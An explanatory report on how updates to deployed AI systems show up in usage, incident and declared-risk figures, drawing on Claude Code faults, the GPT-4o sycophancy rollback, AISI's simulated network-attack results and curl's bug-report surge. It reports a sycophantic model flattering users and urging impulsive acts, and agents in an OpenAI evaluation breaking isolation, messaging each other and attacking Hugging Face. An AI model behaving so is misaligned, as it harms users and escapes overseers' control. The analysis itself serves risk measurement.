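# How small changes in deployed AI systems show up in usage, incident and risk indicators

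## Deployed AI systems, their updates and the indicators that track them

A deployed AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools, safeguards and product through which people use it. Examples are OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software at a user's request. Developers change these systems often, mostly in small steps, and outsiders seldom see the individual changes. Instead, they follow AI through aggregate figures, such as how long people let a system work, how many incidents a database lists, or what danger level a developer has assigned to its newest model. Such a figure is a risk indicator if people track it over time because they think it moves with the chance or amount of harm. Whether it does depends on what happens between a change to the system and the publication of the figure.

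### The parts of a deployed system

The model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Today's language models keep the same weights while people use them, though a developer may collect feedback and train a new version on it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has retrieved it from stored text, without any change to its weights. Under the alternative, continual learning, the weights would change with use, and a safety evaluation would gradually stop describing the deployed system. The Initiative considers this fairly distant for the most advanced models.

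An AI system has parts outside the model that a developer can change without retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Tools let the model act, for example by running code or sending an email. Safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them. Product settings include how much computation the model may use for a reply. Any deliberate change to one of these parts is an update.

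In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to deployed AI systems into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, which developers alter by further training or by quantization (storing them at lower precision so that the model costs less to run). The system layer consists of prompts, classifiers, tool access, document retrieval and request routing. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model. Abraham and Bucknall argue that governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

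Three faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 show how much a change outside the weights can do. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced a month of complaints to three separate updates:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it acts, from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on April 7.
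- On March 26 it shipped an efficiency measure that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had turned up no loss of quality. A broader set of tests, which Anthropic ran during the investigation, included one with a 3% drop, and the line went out again on April 20.

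A deployed model can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that "deepseek-chat", the identifier outside software uses to call a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine providers they examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system answering a request is the one in the safety evaluation. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence. The study covers only what companies disclose, so it doesn't show how often the tested and served systems differ. Still, a test score and a usage figure that carry the same model name may describe different systems.

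### How an update reaches users

In a staged rollout, the developer sends a new version to a growing share of traffic. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with the rest, who keep the old one. A rollback returns everyone to the earlier version. During a rollout, two versions are in use under the same name, and any average over all users blends them. If the new version doubles the frequency of some behaviour and reaches a tenth of the traffic, the overall frequency rises by only 10%.

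In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company typically tests many minor training adjustments separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates the result with fixed test sets, hands-on checks by staff, safety tests and a small A/B test. The A/B test looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI rolled out this update from Thursday to Friday, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted less than a week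 could affect a very large number of conversations.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do when asked, and propensity is how often it does something in ordinary use. The misbehaviour in GPT-4o was a change in propensity. The model had become sycophantic, so it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The earlier version could presumably have written the same sentences on request, so a mathematics or coding test could not have caught the change. Test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. OpenAI concedes that none of its release tests measured sycophancy, and it released the model even though some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off.

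Lowering the default effort setting in Claude Code to medium made ordinary use worse without changing the most the system could do. Users could still choose high effort, but most left the setting at medium and found the program less intelligent. A capability test at the highest setting would have shown no difference.

### Count and rate

An incident count is the number of harmful events that someone has recorded over a period. An incident rate divides that number by exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred:

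incident rate = incidents ÷ exposure

Exposure may consist of conversations, agent actions or miles driven. If a chatbot is involved in 20 incidents over 10 million conversations in one year and 30 incidents over 30 million in the next, the count rises by half while the rate falls from two per million conversations to one. Readers need the count to know how many people came to harm and the rate to know whether a single use has become safer.

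Aviation is the usual model for measuring incidents against usage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, cites an 81-fold fall in fatalities per passenger mile since 1970. This rate can be calculated because airlines' mileage and accidents are both on the public record. For AI, different organizations usually hold the two kinds of data, with outside databases collecting incidents and developers keeping the usage logs.

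### Three families of indicator

Usage indicators come mostly from developers. One current indicator is how long agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, work unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code ran between starting on a request and stopping. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the increase describes a small fraction of use, and it covers only one product from one company. Running time is also a loose proxy for autonomy, let alone danger, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. Other usage measures count different things, such as Anthropic's more recent average of 20 hours a week per Claude Code user, which includes the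 time people spend supervising.

Incident indicators come from outside the companies. Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The database does not rule on whether each allegation is true. One entry from September 2026 concerns an AI transcription tool that falsely wrote in an Australian patient's medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The database does not include harm that nobody reports publicly, and its editors usually leave out malfunctions that a built-in safeguard stops. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of the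 database's entries, adds that voluntary reporting brings sampling bias and that rating incidents one by one misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. New entries can also describe old events. The database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed a police case from 2022 and a knife attack from 2024 among its reports from mid-September 2026.

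Declared risk is a judgement on a scale. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Critical means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both wrote the scale and applied it. The level describes capability, not how often anyone uses the model for an attack, and two models at the same level may differ widely in capability. The scale can also change. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework that contains the levels. If the definitions change, the same level will not indicate the same danger from one year to another.

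### From a change in the system to a published figure

An update affects these indicators through several steps, and the change can grow, shrink or disappear at each one.

1. **Change in the system.** A developer alters the weights, instructions, tools, safeguards or settings, for some users or for all.
2. **Tasks completed.** The system finishes work that it used to fail at, or begins to fail at work that it used to finish.
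3. **Autonomy granted.** Users adjust how much they let the system do without checking, which is its delegated autonomy.
4. **Harmful events.** Some of that use goes wrong. How much depends on the amount of use, on its purpose and on who could have stepped in.
5. **Recorded incidents.** Someone notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and publishes an account, and an editor accepts it.
6. **Detected trend.** An analyst compares periods and judges whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation.
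7. **Declared level.** A developer or regulator decides that the evidence has crossed a line.

Real cases can skip steps or run in reverse order. OpenAI assigned Astra its level based on evaluations and other evidence of what the model can do, an assessment that does not require a trend in recorded incidents. A declared level also leads to new safeguards, which are themselves another update. Complaints about GPT-4o led to a rollback within days, long before the episode could have appeared in any yearly total.

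### Sudden shifts without a visible jump

People who worry that risk could change suddenly while the published figures stay calm may have any of three situations in mind.

Outcomes can jump while capability scores rise smoothly. An agent that can complete only nine of the ten steps of a computer break-in fails, and a slight improvement that lets it complete the tenth makes it succeed. This is a threshold effect, a large change in an outcome from a small change in a quantity that crosses a critical value. The GPT-4o episode was somewhat similar. OpenAI's early assessment was that adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone may have made the model sycophantic when combined. One of them added a training reward for answers that users had rated thumbs-up, and together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode is good evidence that small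 changes can add up abruptly, but weak evidence about smooth gains in capability, because the change was in the model's propensity to flatter users.

Outcomes can also jump without an update, because people change how they use the system. The evidence for this is indirect. Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across several model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected a sharp increase at each launch if capability alone had driven the growth. The company suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed. However, the growth was steady rather than a jump, and Anthropic says the product improved daily, so the data cannot isolate a period in which only the users changed. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's possible explanations include a user base that doubled by mid-February and people returning from holiday projects to narrower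 tasks at work.

The remaining possibility is that a jump occurs but the indicator does not show it. The Claude Code faults are the clearest case. Each of the three updates affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its tests initially reproduced the problem. A programmer who returned to an idle session in early April could experience the full effect of the forgetfulness bug, while someone who never left a session idle for an hour would have avoided it.

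Average test scores can hide changes in the same way. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) ran 25 programming prompts several times each on seven Claude models and scored each type of task separately. Code for database queries and logins was consistent across models, but several models failed at tasks that required a strict data format, producing errors, empty files or code in the wrong programming language. A company whose billing software reads that format would have had a failure, whatever the average score across all 25 prompts. The trial was small and partly manual, and the paper describes it as exploratory.

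## How gradual gains in capability can produce abrupt changes in outcomes

Like the ten-step computer break-in, many jobs people give to AI agents are worth little unless every step works. This is the simplest explanation of how a small gain in capability can make a large difference to the outcomes people see.

### Chained tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent succeeds at each with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. If success at one step does not change the odds at the next, the probability P of completing the whole task is

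P = pⁿ

For a task of 32 steps, the formula gives these values:

| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of at least one complete run in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.99% |

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 98% completes the task about fifteen times as often. An equal gain from 72% to 80% makes no visible difference, because the agent still completes fewer than one attempt in a thousand.

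When failures are rare, the chance P of finishing a task of n steps is roughly e^(−n(1−p)), where p is the success rate per step and n(1−p) is the average number of failures in n steps. Over 32 steps, the average is 3.2 failures at a 90% success rate per step, 1.6 at 95% and 0.64 at 98%. An agent that halves its failure rate can therefore take on tasks twice as long with the same chance of finishing. So measures of capability based on task length, such as the time horizon of the research non-profit METR, can double while the success rate per step rises by only a percentage point or two.

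The curve is steep but smooth, with no critical value. It looks like a step in practice partly because developers release major models months apart, so an observer may see a model that finishes 3% of attempts and then one that finishes 52%, with nothing in between. Someone who can repeat an attempt and keep only the success (last column of the table) needs a much less reliable agent than someone who has one chance. Many forms of misuse allow repetition, so misuse may reach the steep part of the curve earlier than ordinary work that has to succeed the first time.

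### Where the formula goes wrong

In practice, errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent handles 95 of 100 computer networks flawlessly and fails at every step on the other five. Its average success rate per step is 95%, for which the formula gives 19% complete runs, but it actually completes 95% of them. When errors cluster in this way, the completion rate rises in line with average skill instead of rising abruptly.

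Steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and 10% of the time at one other, it finishes 7% of its attempts. If its success rate on the hard step rises to 60%, it finishes 44%, although the average success rate per step has risen by less than two percentage points. This is closer to a true threshold effect than the original formula, because a single hard step blocks all the steps after it.

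Agents can also recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of steps, notices four in five of its failures and gets one more try at each failure it notices. Its effective success rate per step rises to 97.2%, and its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3% to 40%. A developer might achieve this by giving the agent a tool for testing its own work, without changing the model's weights. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning could have the reverse effect, because an agent without a record of what it was doing is less able to notice errors. An early mistake that goes uncaught can also make every later step harder, in which case the agent does worse than its average success rate per step would suggest.

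### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has results for a chain of exactly this length. It runs models through a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the same model completed six of ten, as AISI reported the following month in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

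The table compares AISI's results with the formula. If a run stops at its first failure, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³², so an average from AISI implies a value of p, which in turn implies a share of complete runs. Token budgets limit how much text a model can read and write during an attempt, and therefore how long it can keep working.

| Model and token budget | Average steps | Complete runs | Complete runs by the formula |
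|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | none | under one in a million |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | none | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | none | 22% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | no figure | 3 of 10 | |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | no figure | 6 of 10 | |

These results broadly fit the pattern of gradual gains producing an abrupt change. Over the eighteen months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in 2024 and Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the average number of steps completed at the smaller budget rose almost sixfold, but no run completed the whole attack. At the larger budget, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6 and produced the first three complete runs. A count of complete attacks would have stayed at zero for eighteen months and then risen suddenly, even though the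 average number of steps had been increasing throughout.

The formula fits less closely in detail, since both models with a known average at the larger budget finished fewer runs than it predicts. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from this, because a model with a true completion rate of 22% would still fail all ten about 8% of the time. Stronger evidence that the steps are not equally difficult comes from AISI's other simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An agent with the per-step success rate implied by Mythos Preview's average should have finished it more than 80% of the time. The first version never did, because it got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computing. The newer version finished three of ten attempts.

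A model's performance on separate tasks also does not determine how well it does on a chain of tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's set of 70 separate cyber tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For the most capable models, separate tasks may no longer measure any progress, because AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in its narrower test set every time.

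Two of the changes in the table happened without a new model name. Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when AISI allowed it ten times as many tokens, and AISI found no plateau as token budgets grew. The stronger Mythos Preview was a later version of a model that AISI had already tested. The exact success rates remain uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The counts also differ between sources. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported two completions in ten for GPT-5.5, while AISI later reported three.

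AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. When an attacker has to succeed at every step, small improvements by defenders could prevent many attacks. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an agent at each step, an agent that would otherwise succeed 98% of the time per step would finish 10% of its attacks instead of 52%.

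### Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look so?

The same arithmetic is behind a long dispute about language models. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and far better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples. If abilities arrive this way, tests on today's models are of little use for predicting what the next ones will do.

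Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that most sudden jumps in model ability result from how researchers choose to score the tests. Many tests give full marks for an exactly correct answer and none otherwise. If a model writing a ten-digit number gets each digit right half the time, about one answer in a thousand is entirely correct. At 70% per digit the figure is 3%, and at 90% it is 35%. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly after 70% on a chart of exact answers, even though the average number of correct digits rises steadily from five to seven to nine. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarizes the argument by noting that a non-linear score such as xⁿ, measured at only a few points, looks like a sudden ability even when x grows evenly.

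According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted the earlier results with continuous scores, and most of the jumps became smooth curves. They acknowledged that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

Real-world outcomes often depend on complete success, as exact-match scores do. A payment with nine correct digits out of ten in the account number goes to the wrong account. An attack that stops just short of a protected database exposes none of its data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that looks abrupt on a pass-or-fail score but smooth on a finer one should count as emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what a score means for actual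 mastery of the task, and not only on its mathematical form. By that standard, an exact-match score is the right one whenever partial success is worthless.

Some harms build up gradually and don't require a complete chain of steps. An intruder who has stolen passwords by the tenth step has already done damage, even if the attack later fails, and a chatbot that flatters users a little more does a little more harm. The all-or-nothing argument applies to outcomes that require every step to succeed, and anyone who uses it has to show that the outcome in question does.

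Schaeffer's argument also has a practical use, which the reply does not affect. If a smooth quantity underlies the jump, an evaluator can track it and anticipate the jump. AISI's average step count gave some warning of this kind before the first complete run. However, a small error in the estimate can produce a large error in the forecast. An evaluator who estimates success per step at 95% when it is really 97% will expect 19% of runs to be complete and get 38%.

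### Loss thresholds and luck in training

Later experiments suggest that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots test results against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls gradually during training. The researchers tested copies of models saved at different points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve markedly only once loss fell below a certain value.

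To test the scoring explanation, they replaced accuracy with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that gives equal probability to each of four options scores 0.75, while one that gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of the others scores 0.12. Both measures changed abruptly at the same point as accuracy.

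This result is good evidence that scoring answers as right or wrong does not create the whole effect. It is weaker evidence that anything abrupt happens inside the model, since a continuous measure can still bend sharply. Evaluators can track loss, because two models of different sizes with the same loss may be equally close to the point where performance changes sharply.

Chance in training is another source of jumps. Training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed gives a different model even when everything else is the same. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and tested whether the skill carried over to different lengths. The models' scores fell into two clusters across seeds, with few in between. The clusters remained when exact-answer scoring was replaced with a continuous measure of error, the loss on the worst-predicted token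 in each answer.

When training runs split into those that learn a skill and those that don't, the average over many runs can rise gradually with model size while individual results change suddenly. Suppose one in ten runs learns a skill at a small size and six in ten learn it at a larger size. A developer that can afford to train its largest model only once sees the result of a single run. Partly by luck, its new model might have a skill that the previous one lacked, and a trend fitted to earlier models would not predict when that would happen.

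The small-model study that summarizes Schaeffer's work reports discontinuities of its own. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, shifted together, which the researchers take as a sign of real reorganization. Small models trained on narrow tasks can show that such changes are possible, but not how often they occur in the largest deployed systems or whether a change in vocabulary is related to harm.

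### Tipping among interacting agents

So far each agent has worked alone. When agents respond to one another, an outcome can change abruptly even if no agent becomes more capable.

Imagine a large population of agents that have to settle on one of two names for the same thing, A or B. Everyone begins with A, except for a committed minority that always uses B. Each of the other agents remembers the names it heard from its last three randomly chosen partners and uses whichever was more common. Let c be the size of the committed minority and x the share of the whole population that currently uses B. An ordinary agent switches to B if at least two of its three partners used it, which happens with probability 3x² − 2x³. The share that uses B in the next round is then

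x′ = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

With a committed minority of 5%, B settles at about 6% of the population. With 10%, it settles at 17%, and with 12%, it spreads to everyone. The tipping point is one ninth, or about 11.1%. B stops spreading when x′ = x, which, unless everyone uses B, requires c/(1 − c) = x(1 − 2x). The right-hand side is at most one eighth, so if c is larger than one ninth, B spreads until everyone uses it.

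Unlike the chain of tasks, this system has a true critical value. The switch also does not reverse if the committed agents later disappear, because everyone else still hears only B and keeps using it. A developer who rolled back the update that created the minority would therefore not restore the old convention.

The tipping point of one ninth comes from this invented rule and would be a poor guide to real systems. If ordinary agents copied only their latest partner, a committed minority of any size would eventually win. If they followed the majority of a very large number of partners, the minority would need to be about half the population. The amount of past conversation an agent keeps is a product setting, so an update to its memory could move the tipping point without changing how the agent behaves when tested alone.

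In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged messages, and that many of them joined the attack. This makes the incident a case of collective behaviour, but it does not prove that there was a tipping point.

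### A steady index and a sudden flood of bug reports

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known summary of general capability, has moved fairly evenly. It combines results from many tests into one score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and three other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. For the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a single jump in 2024 and then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, had no such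 break.

The index has therefore risen at a steady rate since that break, but at a different rate than before it. Several accelerating curves fitted the data almost as well as the straight lines did, and the measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI cautions that AI may not have improved as quickly at other kinds of work.

An index like this can rise in a straight line while models go quickly from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at one task after another. In the mathematics measure, Epoch AI used a logistic curve, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. For a typical question, the success rate rises from 12% for a model two units below the difficulty to 88% for a model two units above it, with most of the change happening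 in a short stretch as ability passes difficulty.

Finding security flaws in software may be such a task. Curl is a free program for transferring data over networks, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained throughout 2025 about "AI slop", plausible-looking reports of flaws that did not exist. On February 1, 2026, the project closed its bug bounty, under which it had paid people for finding flaws. In March it went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, an outside platform, and the character of the reports changed. On April 22, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024, before AI reports became common. Almost every report involved AI.

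The rate of reports kept rising. Around the end of May, Stenberg (2026) put it at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day, in *curl up 2026 summary*. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, already a record for one release, and on June 12 Stenberg (2026) counted eighteen in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. By November the project had confirmed 81 that year, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. It had published 188 in its whole history up to early May. The share of reports confirmed was close to that of 2024, so most of the increase in real vulnerabilities since that year came from the higher number of reports rather than from a change in their average accuracy.

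Linux developers described something similar. When hanno (2026) questioned the trend in an online discussion in March, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that it was real, and Stenberg agreed. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, wrote that AI reports had made its security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). He complained mainly about duplicates, because different people kept finding the same bugs. The project's new documentation also states that most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary faults mistaken for security problems, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). Developers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. He calls his poll unscientific, and developers who had received a surge of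 reports had more reason to answer it.

### Why the reports changed so quickly

Torvalds's explanation, which he gave at a conference in May, is that the tools "actually got good enough for a lot of people" in the preceding six months, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. He estimated that the last two kernel releases contained about 20% more changes than earlier ones. This is consistent with a task that depends on several steps. A useful report has to identify a flaw, establish that someone could exploit it and include a demonstration that the maintainers can run. Stenberg says that the demonstration used to be complicated and now takes "just a prompt or two". If that step held people back, a moderate improvement in the tools could have made many more reports possible at once.

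The timing does not fit a simple jump in capability, though, because specialist AI tools were already finding real problems in curl the previous year. By October 17, 2025, maintainers had worked through 809 possible issues from two such tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% had led to fixes, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That figure includes ordinary bugs, so it is not directly comparable with the 15 to 16% of reports that described vulnerabilities in April. Still, AI was already useful for finding bugs at least five months before the change in March. The spring change may have come more from the spread of access to good tools, and of the habit of using them, than from an increase in the underlying ability.

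Changes in curl's own rules also complicate the comparison. Ending payments in February may have driven away people who sent in junk for money, which would raise the average quality of reports even if no tool had improved, but would be unlikely to double the number of reports. In July curl accepted no vulnerability reports, to give its maintainers a rest, so a monthly chart would show a drop that had nothing to do with AI. Later in the year the maintainers became stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which Stenberg notes affects the comparison with earlier reports. When an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, they confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

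Human effort also increased. In early June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week-long examination of curl, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, and reported 22 issues. A week of expert attention would probably have found something with older tools too. Nobody has published how many people were searching or how many scans they ran, so it is impossible to tell from the counts how much more each search finds. Duplicates also inflate the kernel's count, since ten reports of one flaw add ten to the list.

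The evidence best fits a gradual improvement in the tools that crossed a practical threshold for many users at about the same time, followed by rapid adoption, but it does not show how much each contributed. The reports also do not measure harm, because maintainers fix the flaws they confirm, and most of those in curl have been minor. Stenberg (2026) announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the release planned for October 14 would cover 22 vulnerabilities, including the project's first high-severity one since 2023. Attackers can use the same tools, and he expects some projects and users to be slow to apply fixes.

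A fall in the number of discoveries would be just as hard to interpret as the rise. When someone ran Mythos Preview on curl for Stenberg in May, its output listed five vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed one, which was of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing. But he also points out that earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes, which left fewer easy bugs to find. A weaker model might have found more if it had been run on the code before those fixes.

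## How users' trust and adoption change what a system is allowed to do

The autonomy users give an agent can change a great deal while the model stays the same, because users decide how much of what the developer lets it do it may do without supervision. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it edited a file or ran a command. A cautious user read and approved each request, while a more trusting one switched on full auto-approval and came back when the work was done.

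### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Much of the public evidence comes from the study Anthropic published in February 2026, which used two kinds of data. The first was whole Claude Code sessions, 500,000 of them for some analyses, so the researchers could see when users approved, interrupted or redirected the work. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, each a single action by an agent that a customer had built. Anthropic could not link those calls into sessions. Privacy rules also kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations, so they used Claude to estimate how complex and risky each task was and whether a person was involved. Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was, so the study's figures for human oversight are upper bounds.

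Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, but almost every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Anthropic would expect this of a fast-growing product, because new users give the program less freedom and their continued arrival keeps the typical turn length down.

The researchers also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

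The gradual increase in auto-approval may reflect growing trust, but it has other possible causes. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the system more autonomy from the start. They also ran their later sessions on newer models, and some may have needed time to find the auto-approval setting.

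On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise agents less closely on tasks where more can go wrong. But most of this activity was low-risk. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible.

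### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle considerably more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. If the gap is large, autonomy could rise suddenly without a new model, because users or product designers would only have to permit what the system can already do.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's is the time a person would need and turn length is the time the agent runs.

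The two figures also involve different standards of success. If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, one that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks reaches 95% success only on much shorter ones:

5 hours × ln 0.95 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 22 minutes

Failures cluster in practice, so the result is only illustrative. Still, a user who cannot accept a 50% failure rate has good reason to hold back, so some of the apparent overhang may be sensible caution.

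Anthropic's other evidence is that turn length rose smoothly across model releases. This is evidence against a single abrupt cause, but it does not rule out capability as the main cause. The published curve is a seven-day average, which spreads any jump over a week, and people do not all switch to a new model on the same day. People might also give a better model harder tasks, which it would finish sooner, partly by running helper agents in parallel, so turn length would barely change.

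Outside data show a less even pattern. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics to software teams, plotted the longest Claude Code turns separately for each model. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April 2026. A release can therefore produce a visible jump, although this one faded. Early adopters may have been testing the new model's limits. Some long turns also included idle time. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

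The decline after mid-January is better evidence that users can affect how long the longest turns last. Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.6 in February, yet the longest turns did not return to their peak. This may be because the user base doubled, or because a new fast mode for Opus 4.6 produces text two and a half times as quickly.

### When fewer errors lead to more harm

An agent's mistakes do harm when nobody catches them in time. In its simplest form,

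harm per task = error rate × share of errors not caught

A more reliable agent makes fewer errors, but it also gives users less reason to check its work. The table shows what happens when the error rate halves and users check less, by different amounts.

| Tasks with an error | Errors caught | Tasks with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
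| 5% | 85% | 0.75% |

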